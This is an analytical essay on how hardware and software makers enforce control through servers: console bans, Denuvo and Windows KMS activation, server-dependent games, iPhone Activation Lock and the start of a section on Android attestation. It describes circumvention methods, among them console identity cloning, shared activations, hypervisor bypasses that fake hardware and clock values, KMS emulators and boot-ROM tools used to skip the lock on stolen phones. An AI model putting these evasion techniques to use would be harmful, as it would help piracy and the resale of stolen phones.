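An owner could avoid a ban by keeping two consoles, playing copied games on one that never connected and using the other for Xbox Live. People who had only a banned console could still find opponents through XLink Kai, a program that carried a console's local-network play over the internet. One reader described playing *Modern Warfare 2* with strangers this way. Microsoft could not block him because the games did not use its servers, but another reader warned that some such services tolerated cheating.

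The most ambitious way to evade a ban was to copy an unbanned console's identity onto a banned one. Each console stored the data that identified it to Xbox Live internally, protected by a key unique to its processor, so an evader had to break that local protection and have a genuine, unbanned console. Digital Trends reported warnings that using both consoles on Xbox Live at the same time could get both banned, since the same identity would appear in two places. If Microsoft banned the copied identity, the original console lost access too. Because every console had its own key, nobody could let all the banned consoles back in by releasing a single secret, the way someone released the table behind HDCP.

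### Sony and Nintendo

Sony was slower to use bans. In 2009 The Register knew of no case in which Sony had removed a modified PlayStation 3 from its network. After hackers obtained the console's signing key, Sony announced in February 2011 that it would permanently cut off PlayStation 3s that used circumvention devices or unauthorised software.

Starting with version 3.60 of the PlayStation 3's system software, Sony also encrypted new games with new keys and hid those keys in the update, so even owners who played offline needed it for new games. Owners who stayed on version 3.55, which hackers could easily modify, could not play those games or reach the PlayStation Network, according to GamesIndustry.biz. Late in 2011 the site judged that the PlayStation 3 had gone from the most compromised console on the market to the most secure. However, the keys had to be somewhere in the console for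 the games to run, and in October 2012 hackers published the ones that opened the later versions.

Nintendo gave each Switch console and each game cartridge its own certificate. The console's certificate identifies it to Nintendo's servers, and the console also presents the cartridge's certificate when the player goes online. If many consoles present the same cartridge's certificate, Nintendo can tell that someone has copied the cartridge, much as Microsoft could with hard drives. A hacker known as SciresM described this system in 2018, soon after the boot-ROM flaw had opened the Switch to hackers. The flaw let owners control their consoles, but it did not give them new certificates for copied games.

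Nintendo released the Switch 2 on 5 June 2025. A month earlier it had changed its American user agreement to say it could make a device permanently unusable, in whole or in part, if the owner broke the rules on modification and copying. Within two weeks of launch, people who had used the MIG Flash, a cartridge that holds copies of Switch games, reported that their new consoles had lost access to Nintendo's online services. Some said they had copied only games they owned, but the server cannot check that.

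A banned Switch 2 still runs games from ordinary cartridges, but it cannot download anything. Nintendo sells some boxed Switch 2 games as "game-key cards", which contain only permission to download the game. The ban therefore blocks some boxed games, whereas an Xbox 360 banned in 2009 could still play games from the disc. Innocent buyers also risk losing access. One owner said that he lost it after playing second-hand Switch cartridges, and that Nintendo restored it when he sent evidence of the purchase. An earlier owner had probably copied a cartridge before selling it, so the buyer and the copier would have presented the same certificate.

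### The owner's choice as an inequality

An owner who thinks only about money will modify a console if what he gains is worth more than what he expects to lose. Write V for the value of unlocked use after paying for the modification, p for the chance of a ban, O for the value of the online play he would lose, and R for the price of a replacement console. He modifies if:

V > p(O + R)

Prices from late 2009 allow a rough calculation. Shops typically charged about $100 to modify an Xbox, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft barring modded Xboxes from Xbox Live*, and MTLR put the average game at around $50. If the owner copies games he would otherwise have bought, V is $50 per game, minus the $100 modification. The cheapest new Xbox 360 cost about $200, and a year of Xbox Live cost $50. O is at least the price of the subscription, since a keen player would pay more to keep his online games,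 so the table also includes an owner who values them at $300.

| Copied games he would have bought | V | Highest chance of a ban worth risking, if O is $50 | The same, if O is $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $50 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | $150 | 60% | 30% |
| 7 | $250 | 100% | 50% |

An owner who copied seven games would break even, even if he was certain to be banned, unless he cared a good deal about playing online. These figures probably overstate the deterrent, because few people lost both online play and the price of a replacement console. Anyone who bought a replacement could move his account to it and lost only a short period of online play, while anyone who didn't buy one kept the $200. However, many people copy games that they would never have paid $50 for, which reduces the gain from copying.

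The ban figures do not give a value for p. The Register's 3 per cent is a share of all members, but estimating p requires the share of modified consoles that Microsoft caught, which nobody has published. An owner could also make p nearly zero by never connecting. ABC News' *Who's Online?*, citing a document it could not authenticate, reported in early 2009 that 56 per cent of 28 million Xbox 360 owners paid for Xbox Live. For most of the remaining 12 million or so, O was small, so they had little reason to connect and little to lose from a ban.

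An owner could avoid the risk of a ban by keeping an unmodified console for Xbox Live and buying a second one to play copied games offline. At $200, the second console was a poor bargain for anyone who expected to escape a ban. The 2009 ban wave made it a much better one, because a banned console cost about $70 and often came already modified, while a shop charged $100 to modify the owner's existing machine. The buyer of a banned console recovered the cost with the second copied game.

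A Switch 2 owner risked losing $470, compared with $250 for the Xbox 360. The console cost $450 at launch, and a year of Nintendo's basic online subscription cost $20. If a ban were certain, he would have to avoid buying eight games at $60 each to cover the loss, not counting the price of the MIG Flash. In 2025 that cartridge played only games made for the older Switch.

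## Online activation and games that need their server

Microsoft could punish the owners of modified consoles because they wanted something only its servers offered. The publisher of a single-player game has little to withhold, since the whole game usually sits on the customer's computer. Companies that sell such products have still used servers to control whether a copy runs at all. In the simplest design, the copy contacts the server once for permission. A stricter design makes the permission expire, and the strictest keeps part of the product on the server, so a copy without a connection is incomplete.

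### Activating a game once

Denuvo is software that publishers build into PC games to stop piracy. It belongs to the security company Irdeto and first appeared in 2014 in the football game *FIFA 15*, according to Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end*. Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End?* describes how it works. When a player first starts the game, Denuvo contacts its server and obtains a token based on the computer's components. After that, the game runs without a connection, while hundreds of checks scattered through its code continue to test the copy. Denuvo also converts parts of the game into a private format, which makes the checks hard to find and remove.

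The server therefore acts only briefly, and after that the check runs locally. A game copied to a friend's computer won't run because that computer's components don't match the token. The same check can also block a buyer who changes his own machine. Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone* reports that people playing *Pragmata* on Linux hit a limit of five machines. Each new version of Proton, the program that lets Windows games run on Linux, counted as another machine, and going over such limits can lock a buyer out for 24 hours.

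Pirates used the activation system itself to play games they hadn't bought, without breaking any code. In Discord and Telegram groups, people queued for someone who had bought the game to lend them a login or activate it remotely on their computer. They then switched the shop's program to offline mode and could play the game to the end. The token was genuine, and the server had no sure way to tell a customer's new computer from a stranger's. But somebody had to handle each copy individually, so the method spread more slowly than a file that anyone can download.

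Removing Denuvo from a game, which hackers call a full crack, took much more skill. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* gives rough dates. The first version held for about a month. An upgrade then held for about a year and a half, until hackers were again releasing cracks on launch day in 2017. New layers of disguise in 2018 restored delays of weeks or months, and hackers caught up in 2019. From 2020 to 2025, apparently only two people were working on Denuvo, and most games stayed uncracked. Denuvo's success in those years may owe as much to the shortage of capable attackers as to the software itself.

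### Activation servers that customers run themselves

Large organisations did not want thousands of computers each contacting Microsoft to activate Windows. For Windows XP, released in 2001, Microsoft gave them volume keys that skipped activation, and one of those keys leaked before the system went on sale. With Windows Vista, which business customers could buy from November 2006, Microsoft introduced the Key Management Service (KMS), which lets an organisation run its own activation server after Microsoft authorises it once. Each computer requests a permission from that server that lasts 180 days, and tries to renew it every seven days. The server grants no permissions to desktop computers until at least 25 have requested one, a threshold meant to make it useless to individuals.

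Within weeks pirates were sharing a ready-made KMS server that ran in a virtual machine. Others later wrote small programs that only imitated a KMS server. The imitations worked because Windows recognised a KMS server by secrets that were the same in every copy of that version, so anyone who extracted them from one copy could answer requests from all of them. Apple's phones avoid this weakness because they hold only a public key. Microsoft changed the protocol in later versions of Windows, but every copy again contained the new secrets, and pirates updated their emulators.

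An emulator can ignore the threshold of 25 and renew the permission indefinitely, so the 180-day expiry has almost no effect on its user. Microsoft receives no message when this happens. It had moved verification to a machine on the customer's premises, which suited honest organisations but made the verifier easy to replace.

### Running beneath the operating system

In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a new way around Denuvo, using the game *Persona 5 Royal*. The method uses a hypervisor, here a program that runs beneath Windows and controls what Windows and its programs can learn about the computer. When Denuvo checks the machine, the hypervisor returns the values an approved machine would return. Hackers call this a bypass, not a crack, because it leaves the game's code mostly intact.

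To crack a game fully, hackers have to find and disable its checks. A hypervisor only has to return answers that the checks accept, so hackers could adapt it quickly from one game to the next. Tom's Hardware reports that a bypassed copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared one hour after release. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reports that *Pragmata* was bypassed two days before its official launch.

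These bypasses make the user's computer less secure. Early versions required users to switch off most of the low-level protections in Windows, and later ones still required them to lower some protections and install a driver written by pirates. Some well-known distributors of pirated games at first refused to carry the bypasses for this reason. One of the people releasing them argued that Denuvo could never properly detect a program running beneath Windows, because Denuvo itself runs as an ordinary application. Irdeto spokesman Daniel Butschek said in March 2026 that the company was preparing stronger versions of Denuvo and would not move it below the operating system to do so.

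On 27 April 2026 a list of Denuvo games kept on the Reddit forum CrackWatch showed none left to break. Tom's Hardware based its headline, *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*, on that list. The headline overstates the result, because most of the games had a bypass, not a crack, and some virtual-reality games had neither. The list also left out games that need a connection to an online server, as Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* points out.

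### A token that expires after 14 days

In the same week, a bypass developer called Andreh reported that three games from the publisher 2K, *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*, had started requiring a new token every 14 days. According to VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM*, a game whose token has run out will not load until the player goes online to get another. VGC presented this as a claim, and none of the reports quotes 2K or Irdeto confirming it. Irdeto had promised stronger versions about a month earlier but did not mention an expiry date, so the evidence is mainly what hackers observed in the games.

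It is also unclear whether the new check stopped the bypass. Tom's Hardware wrote that the bypass could not imitate the check, because the token comes from Denuvo's own server. *Denuvo, 2K Games Add 14-Day Online Check-Ins To Counter Piracy* reports a contrary claim from a Reddit user who said he represented DenuvOwO, the team behind many of the bypasses. He said the team had updated its releases of all three games, and of *TopSpin 2K25*, to make the computer report a date when an old token was still valid.

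Nobody independent seems to have tested that claim in public, but the mechanism is plausible. A fresh random number can protect the token's renewal, but a game that starts offline with a token it already holds exchanges nothing with the server. It only compares the token's date with the computer's clock, and a hypervisor can control the time the game reads. Tom's Hardware would then be right that the bypass cannot produce a new token, but the pirates would not need one.

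*NBA 2K27* apparently came out in 2026 without Denuvo, the first game in the series to do so for several years, according to *Irdeto теряет клиентов*, a report on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru. 2K may have decided that Denuvo wasn't worth keeping, but the report doesn't establish the reason.

### How long a cut-off device keeps running

If the clock is honest, the lifetime of a token limits how long a device can run after it loses contact with the server or the server refuses to renew. Write T for the lifetime and a for the token's age when the cut-off comes. The device has T − a left. If it renews only when the old token expires, and the cut-off comes at a random moment, every age from 0 to T is equally likely and the average time left is:

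(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − a) da = T/2

A game cut off from its server can keep running for at most T, the lifetime of its token, if it renewed just before the cut-off. With a 14-day token, a game runs for seven days on average after the cut-off, and if many copies are cut off together, about half have stopped after a week. The same calculation applies to AI chips that need a renewed licence to run.

Devices can also renew early. If a device renews a T-day token every r days, the token is never more than r days old, and the average time left rises to T − r/2 days. A Windows computer that renews a 180-day KMS permission every seven days has 176.5 days left on average. A 14-day token renewed daily would have 13.5.

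Early renewal protects honest customers from outages. If games renew a 14-day token only when it expires, about 21 per cent of regular players (3/14) will have their token run out during a three-day server outage. If games renew daily, anyone who connected the day before the outage can keep playing throughout. But daily renewal also gives a pirate who plans to go offline almost the full 14 days of play, compared with an average of seven under renewal at expiry if he cannot choose when to disconnect.

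Irregular players do worse than these figures suggest, because nothing renews the token until they next start the game. Someone who plays at random times, once a week on average, has a valid token for 14 days and then none for about seven. If they lose their connection unexpectedly, there is a one-in-three chance that the game has already locked. VGC mentions one person likely to be locked out, the owner of a handheld PC who travels with a game after not playing it for two weeks.

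Expiry has its clearest effect on shared activations. *Pragmata* players met a limit of five machines. If an account can activate five more after each 24-hour lockout, one bought copy with permanent tokens could unlock 35 computers a week, and they would all stay unlocked. With 14-day tokens, if each renewal used up one of the five places, the same copy could support at most 70 computers at a time, and its owner would have to reactivate each one every 14 days. Expiry does not limit a bypass that falsifies the date, because the old token keeps working for as long as the date is falsified.

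### Games that leave part of themselves on the server

Some publishers have tried to make copies unusable offline by keeping data the game needs on their own servers. Ubisoft did this with the PC version of *Assassin's Creed II* in March 2010. The game had no multiplayer mode but required a constant connection, and it fetched small pieces of data from Ubisoft as the player advanced. Hackers could not crack it just by removing a check, because the missing data would still stop the game. Instead, they collected the server's replies from people playing legitimate copies and supplied them locally. The server sent every player the same data, so replies collected once worked for everyone. A complete cracked version circulated in late April, six or seven weeks after launch.

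Blizzard went much further with *Diablo III* in May 2012. Its servers controlled the monsters and decided what treasure they dropped, even when someone played alone. The customer's computer mostly drew the result. Volunteers began writing a substitute server, Mooege, during the 2011 test period, but when the game came out players could do little more on it than log in and move around. The volunteers had to recreate the behaviour of thousands of game elements by watching the real server from outside. Later projects took years to make much more of the game playable.

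The console editions of Diablo III, which Blizzard began selling in 2013, ran offline. Blizzard evidently could put the whole game on the customer's machine, and the PC version's protection lasted because Blizzard chose to keep part of the game on its servers.

*SimCity*, a city-building game from Electronic Arts' studio Maxis, appeared to use the same design in March 2013. It required a constant connection, and Maxis's general manager, Lucy Bradshaw, said that its servers performed a significant share of the calculations. Within about ten days, a player altered the game so that it no longer ended the session when the connection dropped. His city kept running because the simulation was on the local computer. The servers did handle saved games and dealings between neighbouring cities, so the altered version lost both.

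Maxis released an offline mode a year later and said that its engineers had spent more than six months on it. Bradshaw's claim was therefore partly fair, since a finished offline product took real work, though a pirate or an impatient customer may accept a much less finished one.

| Product | What the server supplied | Time to a public way round it | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Vista, volume editions (2006) | A renewable 180-day permission | Weeks | Nothing |
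| *Assassin's Creed II* (2010) | Data needed to advance | Six or seven weeks | Nothing important |
| *Diablo III* on PC (2012) | Monsters, treasure and quests | Years for most of the game | Much of the game at first |
| *SimCity* (2013) | Saved games and links between cities | About ten days | Saving and neighbouring cities |

The delay grew with the amount of work somebody had to redo. A requirement to stay connected added little delay by itself, as *SimCity* showed, and data that a server sends to every customer protected a game only until people had collected it. Only *Diablo III* forced imitators to rewrite a large part of the product, and to do this, Blizzard had to run servers even for people who played alone.

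### Substitute servers in court

Blizzard had already encountered substitute servers with Battle.net, its free service that let owners of games such as *StarCraft* find opponents online. Battle.net refused players whose copy had an invalid serial key or one already in use. In 1998 volunteers who complained of cheating and delays on the official service began writing bnetd, an open-source program that did the same job and could run on anyone's computer. bnetd had no list of valid keys, so it accepted every key, and people with pirated copies could play there too.

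Blizzard sued the volunteers who developed bnetd, and in *Davidson & Associates v. Jung* (2005) a federal appeals court ruled against them. It held that they had broken the licence agreements they accepted when installing the games, which forbade reverse engineering, and that bnetd circumvented Battle.net's key check in breach of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Act lets programmers study a product to make their own software work with it, but the court found that this exception did not cover a program that enabled piracy. The ruling stopped those developers, but the source code was already in circulation and other people continued the work under another name.

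Denuvo now relies on the same act. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that in September 2026 the company sued an anonymous hacker called voices38 in a federal court in California over full cracks of 26 games. Denuvo owns none of those games, so it could not sue for copyright infringement, but the act lets anyone harmed by circumvention sue. Van der Sar knew of no earlier American suit by Denuvo against a cracker. Denuvo's lawyers hoped to identify the defendant through seven accounts on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, because a cracker normally has to buy a game before cracking it.

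The DenuvOwO team disbanded, reportedly citing the suit as a concern, according to VGC's *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker*. The suit had less effect on its target, voices38. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that records from Steam's owner and two other companies did not reveal who he was, and that someone deleted one of the Steam accounts on the day the court approved the request. Meanwhile, voices38 had fully cracked *Phantom Blade Zero* less than a month after its release, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero's Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*.

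### What a few weeks are worth to a publisher

A publisher can profit from copy protection that is eventually cracked, provided that the crack comes late enough. In a 2024 study of 86 Denuvo games sold on Steam, William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina estimated how late it must come. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so he inferred weekly sales from data such as new customer reviews and active player counts. He then compared cracked games with uncracked games that had been on sale for the same time.

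A game cracked in its first week lost about 20 per cent of its total revenue on average, and the loss shrank the longer the protection held. After 12 weeks, a crack made no measurable difference on average. Some press summaries apply the 20 per cent figure to any cracked game. PCGamesN is more careful, reporting a loss of up to 20 per cent for a crack in the first week.

By this standard, Denuvo's first version, which held for about a month, covered only part of the valuable period. The version that lasted a year and a half covered all of it, as did the protection on most releases from 2020 to 2025. The bypasses of 2026 arrived within hours of launch or even before it, leaving none of the period covered. A bypass may cost a publisher less revenue than an ordinary crack released at the same time, because many people will not lower their computer's defences to play a pirated game. Volckmann's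 data end before bypasses existed, so they cannot be used to test this.

Denuvo costs about $25,000 a month for each game, plus further fees, according to leaked documents and industry estimates cited by Outlook Respawn. If the alternative were a crack in the first week and a 20 per cent loss of revenue, three months of protection would cost $75,000 and pay for itself on any game that would earn more than $375,000 in total without that loss, before the further fees. This calculation probably overstates Denuvo's value a little, because it assumes that an unprotected game loses as much as one whose protection fails at once, and it leaves out buyers who avoid games with Denuvo. Hackers may also choose the most popular games first, which makes cracked and uncracked titles harder to compare.

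Publishers behave as though Denuvo is useful for only a short time. Capcom and Square Enix often remove it some months after launch, which ends the monthly fee and means paying players no longer have to pass the check.

### What paying players lost

When a product needs a server's approval to run, customers may be unable to use it if the server fails. Within days of the launch of *Assassin's Creed II*, an attack flooded Ubisoft's servers, and some buyers could not play the game they had installed. So many people tried to connect when *Diablo III* launched that its "Error 37" message became a joke among players. *SimCity* had such server trouble in its first week that Amazon temporarily stopped selling the download. Pirated copies of *Assassin's Creed II*, once they existed, did not need Ubisoft's servers. Ubisoft relaxed the game's constant-connection requirement within a year.

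A publisher can also add an online requirement after the sale. Techdirt objected that 2K's reported 14-day check came in an update to games people had already bought, and hackers said neither the shop pages nor the licence terms disclosed it properly. PlayStation owners feared something similar that month, when they noticed a 30-day timer on newly bought games. Sony later said this was a one-time licence check, according to Engadget's *Your digital game library is yours, until it's not* (2026).

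Closing a server does the most damage because it is permanent. Ubisoft shut down the servers of *The Crew*, a racing game that needed a constant connection, in March 2024. Disc copies stopped working along with downloaded ones. In September 2025 volunteers released a substitute server that made the game playable again. In this case, the people who wanted server emulation were mostly customers who had paid for the game.

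*NBA 2K25* will lose its servers at the end of 2026, a little over two years after launch. Multiplayer will stop, and so will MyCareer, a single-player story mode, because its progress and virtual currency depend on 2K's servers, according to Gamereactor's *NBA 2K25's Online Era Ends, Taking MyCareer With It* (2026). 2K says that four other modes will remain playable offline. On PC, if the game still has Denuvo's reported 14-day check, those modes will work only while Denuvo's server keeps issuing tokens, unless 2K removes the check.

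## Stolen phones and activation servers

Denuvo's server checks whether a copy of a game may run on a particular computer. In September 2013 Apple introduced a similar check for whole phones, called Activation Lock, to make stolen iPhones hard to resell. Unlike a software pirate, a phone thief rarely wants the product for himself. He needs a buyer who wants a working phone, so an imperfect lock can still deter him if it lowers the resale price enough.

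### What happens when a thief erases an iPhone

An owner turns on Activation Lock by signing in to an Apple account and switching on Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices. Apple's server then links the phone to that account. A thief who doesn't know the passcode has to erase the phone before anyone else can use it. Erasing it removes the passcode but not the server's record.

According to Apple's *Activation Lock security*, the phone requests an activation certificate from Apple's server during setup, just after the user chooses a Wi-Fi network. If Activation Lock is on, the phone asks for the account name and password of the person who turned it on, and setup does not continue without a valid certificate. The check therefore fails closed, so a thief who keeps an erased phone offline cannot get past the setup screens.

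According to an Apple support page, the phone contacts the server only when someone activates or recovers it. An owner can use a working iPhone offline indefinitely, and an outage at Apple affects only people who are setting up a phone. Because a thief usually has to erase the phone and an owner seldom does, the check causes honest owners much less trouble than a 14-day token causes game players.

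As with other tokens, the final check runs on the device itself, so someone who controls the phone's software may be able to skip the setup screens. Newer Macs enforce the lock earlier, in the code that runs before the operating system. That code won't load macOS without a signed local policy, which an erased Mac can create only after Apple's server has activated it.

### Blocklists of serial numbers

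Mobile networks had a remote check before Activation Lock. Every phone gives the network its IMEI, a serial number, when it connects, and operators can refuse service to any phone whose IMEI is on a list of stolen phones. In Britain, an operator blocks a phone within 24 hours of the owner's report, and the other networks block it within 48 hours, according to the Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014).

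A blocked phone still starts, runs apps and connects to Wi-Fi. It loses only mobile service, much as a banned Xbox 360 lost only Xbox Live. But Xbox Live was a single service run by Microsoft, whereas a phone can use hundreds of networks around the world. Operators can share their lists through their trade association, the GSMA, but foreign operators don't have to act on them, and one that ignores the British list gains a paying customer.

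A phone's IMEI does not prove which device is sending it. Technicians can change the IMEI on some phones, and in 2002 Britain made it a crime to do so without the manufacturer's consent.

### The fall in thefts after 2013

In February 2015 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, published figures with officials from San Francisco and London that showed large falls in phone theft. The Register (2015) listed them with their periods:

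| City | Period | All smartphones | iPhones |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | January 2013 to December 2014 | down 16% | down 25% |
| San Francisco | January 2013 to December 2014 | down 27% | down 40% |
| London | October 2013 to October 2014 | down 40% | not listed |

London's result is uncertain because sources disagree about which thefts halved. MacRumors (2015) reported that iPhone thefts there fell by 50 per cent in the year after Activation Lock's launch, while SC Magazine reported that average monthly thefts of all mobile phones halved. The American figures cover periods that begin eight months before Activation Lock existed, so they may include a decline that the lock did not cause.

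The best reason to credit the lock is that iPhone thefts fell faster than thefts of other phones. In San Francisco, if s is the iPhone's share of smartphone thefts at the start and d is the fall in thefts of other smartphones, then:

0.27 = 0.40s + d(1 − s)

If iPhones made up two thirds of thefts, thefts of other phones fell by only about 1 per cent, and almost the whole decline came from iPhones. If iPhones made up half, thefts of other phones fell by 14 per cent, suggesting another cause, such as better policing or other makers' locks. Figures from 2014 suggest that some thieves switched brands. In San Francisco, iPhone thefts had fallen by 38 per cent while Samsung thefts had risen by 12 per cent, though iPhones were still by far the most stolen (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014).

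The Home Office had more detailed data, covering thefts in London from August 2012 to 5 January 2014. iPhone thefts rose when Apple released the lock, because it released two new iPhones at the same time, then fell below their previous trend by between 3 and 15 a day. Londoners reported almost 100,000 stolen phones in 2013, over half of them iPhones, so thieves were taking at least about 130 iPhones a day. The fall attributable to the lock was therefore between 2 and 11 per cent, far smaller than the halving that officials later announced. However, the data ended less than four months after the launch, when many thieves and buyers may not yet have known about the lock.

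Police intelligence also indicated that the black-market price of some iPhones had dropped, which was the lock's intended effect. But London's police had started their own campaign against phone theft in February 2013, with extra patrols and checks on second-hand dealers. The Home Office concluded that nobody could say definitively what had caused the wider fall in thefts from the person across England and Wales. Officials in the three cities were less cautious about the cause, and they were also campaigning for laws requiring such locks on every smartphone. Minnesota and California passed such laws in 2014.

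### London ten years later

The decline did not last. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025. The force covers all of London except the small financial district. These totals appear to include only phones taken from a person, by stealth or by force, whereas the 2013 figure of almost 100,000 also included phones left on tables and taken in burglaries. Mata's *What to do if you are the victim of a phone theft* gives 117,211 for 2024, which may be more comparable. If so, thieves took more phones in London in 2024 than in 2013, the year Apple launched the lock.

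The lock did not turn thieves away from iPhones either. SMARTmania's *Android zahodí, iPhone ukradnou*, a Czech article that draws on the news site London Centric, reports that iPhones make up about 80 per cent of stolen phones but only 46 per cent of British sales. Relative to sales, an iPhone is therefore roughly 4.7 times as likely to be stolen as another phone. One victim saw a thief on a bicycle look at his Samsung, throw it on the ground and ride off. iPhones evidently remained worth stealing despite the lock, which other makers had since copied.

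There is less evidence from other places. Malwarebytes' *Stolen iPhones could soon be worth a lot less to thieves* (2026) reports about 1.4 million phone thefts in the United States in 2023, but a single year's figure does not show a trend.

By early 2025 London's Metropolitan Police had given Apple the details of 4,177 stolen iPhones. The force reported in *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* that 70 per cent had Activation Lock switched on and 84 per cent later connected to Apple's network. At least 54 per cent of the phones therefore had the lock on and still connected, which is at least 77 per cent of the locked phones.

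Police treated this as evidence that the lock was failing, but a locked phone has to contact Apple's server to learn that it is locked, so a thief who tried and failed to set one up might also have produced a connection. The force said it was still working with Apple to understand the data.

### How thieves got past the lock

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM, the permanent start-up code, of iPhones from the 4S to the X. As with the Nintendo Switch, the maker could not repair units it had already sold. Anyone with the phone and a USB cable could take control before the operating system loaded, and tools soon appeared that let thieves use this to skip the setup screens. Early tools typically left the phone unable to make mobile calls or sign in to iCloud, because these functions needed Apple's server or a certificate that only the server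 could sign. iPhones that Apple has introduced since 2018 have chips without the flaw.

The server removes the lock for anyone who enters the right password, so other thieves try to get the password from the owner. They contact victims on their other devices while posing as trusted organisations, and London's police report that some use threats. Like sharing Denuvo activations, this takes work for each unit. But stealing a phone also takes work, so the extra effort matters less to a thief than to a software pirate.

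Criminals also had software that reset stolen iPhones despite Apple's protections, according to 9to5Mac. A reset phone could be sold abroad as if it were new. In 2026, Apple used information from the police to block this software. It also strengthened Stolen Device Protection, which makes it harder to change security settings or erase a phone. LBC's *'You need to give up'* reported in June 2026 that, according to Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, the share of stolen phones being reactivated had dropped from around 80 per cent to 20 per cent or less.

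The new figure may be too low because it covers recent thefts, and a phone stolen a few weeks earlier may still be on its way to a buyer. The old figure may be too high if it came from the sample of 4,177, in which failed setup attempts could have counted as connections.

Thefts in London fell in 2026, but the timing is only limited evidence that Apple's change helped. Police recorded 39,793 offences from January to August, down from 49,136 in the same months of 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* had put the fall for January to May at 6,700 offences, or 20.6 per cent. That leaves a fall of about 16 per cent for June to August, so the decline did not speed up after Rowley announced the improvement. Thefts had also been falling since 2025, when police began using drones and faster electric bikes and making many more arrests. Street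 prices may take longer than a summer to respond.

### Phones sold for parts

A thief who cannot sell a whole phone can still sell its screen, battery and cameras. Rowley expected gangs to do this and said that it earned them less. How much less determines how far the lock can reduce theft. Write q for the share of stolen phones that somebody can reactivate, W for the price of a working phone and P for the value of its parts. A dealer who doesn't know in advance which phones he can reactivate expects to receive, for each one:

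qW + (1 − q)P

Suppose q falls from 80 to 20 per cent, as Rowley's figures imply. The dealer's expected income then drops by a third if the parts are worth half as much as the phone, and by two thirds if they are worth a tenth as much. Even a perfect lock on the whole phone could not push the price of a stolen phone below the value of its parts.

Apple tried to reduce the value of parts from stolen iPhones by extending Activation Lock to them, a change it announced in April 2024 and released with that autumn's iPhone software. If a phone under repair detects a supported part from a locked or lost iPhone, it restricts the part's calibration. The part may still work, but less well, so it keeps some of its value. The restriction also depends on the repaired phone being able to identify the part, so it doesn't cover simple components or scrap.

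### Phones that leave the country

Of the iPhones in the police sample that reconnected to a network, 80 per cent did so outside Britain, most often in Algeria, followed by China. These phones made up about two thirds of the whole sample. British blocklists had no effect on phones that reconnected in countries that did not use them.

The trade is well organised. In December 2024 staff at a warehouse near Heathrow Airport found a box of about 1,000 iPhones on its way to Hong Kong, according to The National's *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft* (2026). Police traced it to a gang that they blame for sending up to 40,000 phones to China in 2024 and 2025. They put this at around 40 per cent of the phones stolen in London at the time, though it is nearer a quarter of the thefts recorded over those two full years. The gang paid street thieves about $400 a phone and resold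 some for up to $5,000. LBC reports that a phone from London is worth more in China than a local one because it lacks the Chinese authorities' restrictions. Export therefore both avoided the blocklist and raised the price.

Thieves keep stolen phones offline in transit. In September 2026 police officers waded into a pond to recover six foil-wrapped phones that a suspect had thrown there. Foil blocks a phone's signals so that its owner can't track it, but Activation Lock still applies when the buyer unwraps the phone and tries to set it up.

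Activation Lock works as well in Algiers as in London because an iPhone needs the same company's certificate in both places. A blocklist works only where operators choose to apply it, and the operators who serve the buyers of stolen phones have little reason to. Tatar-inform's *Реестр смартфонов для борьбы с мошенниками и кражами создадут в России* reports that Russia plans to start a national register of IMEI numbers in March 2027, and that from September 2028 only registered phones will be able to connect to its networks. But people who bring in a phone they bought abroad will be able to register it themselves for free. Unless the register also draws on foreign blocklists, a buyer could register a phone stolen in London.

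A seller who wants control over goods after they cross a border, whether phones or smuggled AI chips, needs a check that the device cannot work without and that no foreign operator can waive. London's police asked Apple and Google for something similar, a worldwide block on cloud services for any phone its owner reports stolen. The block would need safeguards, because a dishonest seller could report a phone stolen after selling it and leave the buyer with the loss, as happened to buyers of banned consoles.

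## Services that ask a device to prove its hardware

Some phone apps refuse to work on phones that their owners have modified. A bank may worry about malicious software, and a game publisher about cheats. The app's server cannot examine the phone, so it asks the phone for attestation. Streaming companies want similar proof before they stream a film, and so do companies that send confidential data to rented processors. All of these checks depend on private keys that are supposed to stay inside the hardware.

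### Asking a phone about itself

Google's first attestation service for Android was SafetyNet. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) describes how it worked. The app's server generated a random number and sent it to the phone. Google's software on the phone ran several checks and sent the results to Google, which returned a signed answer. The app passed that answer to its own server, which verified Google's signature and decided whether to serve the phone.

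An owner could not reuse an old answer or forge Google's signature, but the evidence behind the signature was weak. The checks looked for signs that the owner had rooted the phone (taken full control of its operating system) or unlocked the bootloader, the program that loads that system. According to *Vronicle* (2021), these checks ran in the operating system itself. An owner who controlled the operating system could therefore make the phone appear unmodified, and Google would sign the wrong result. A popular rooting tool called Magisk faked the results automatically. Nobody had to steal a key, because the checks did not depend on any secret that a modified phone lacked.

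Google addressed this by taking the evidence from hardware. Most phone processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the main operating system cannot read. The manufacturer installs a private key there, with a certificate that links it to a root key held by Google. When the phone starts, its start-up code records in the TEE whether the bootloader is locked and who signed the operating system. On request, the TEE signs that record together with the server's random number. Rooting the phone no longer lets the owner fake the evidence, because the owner's software cannot read the key or change the record.

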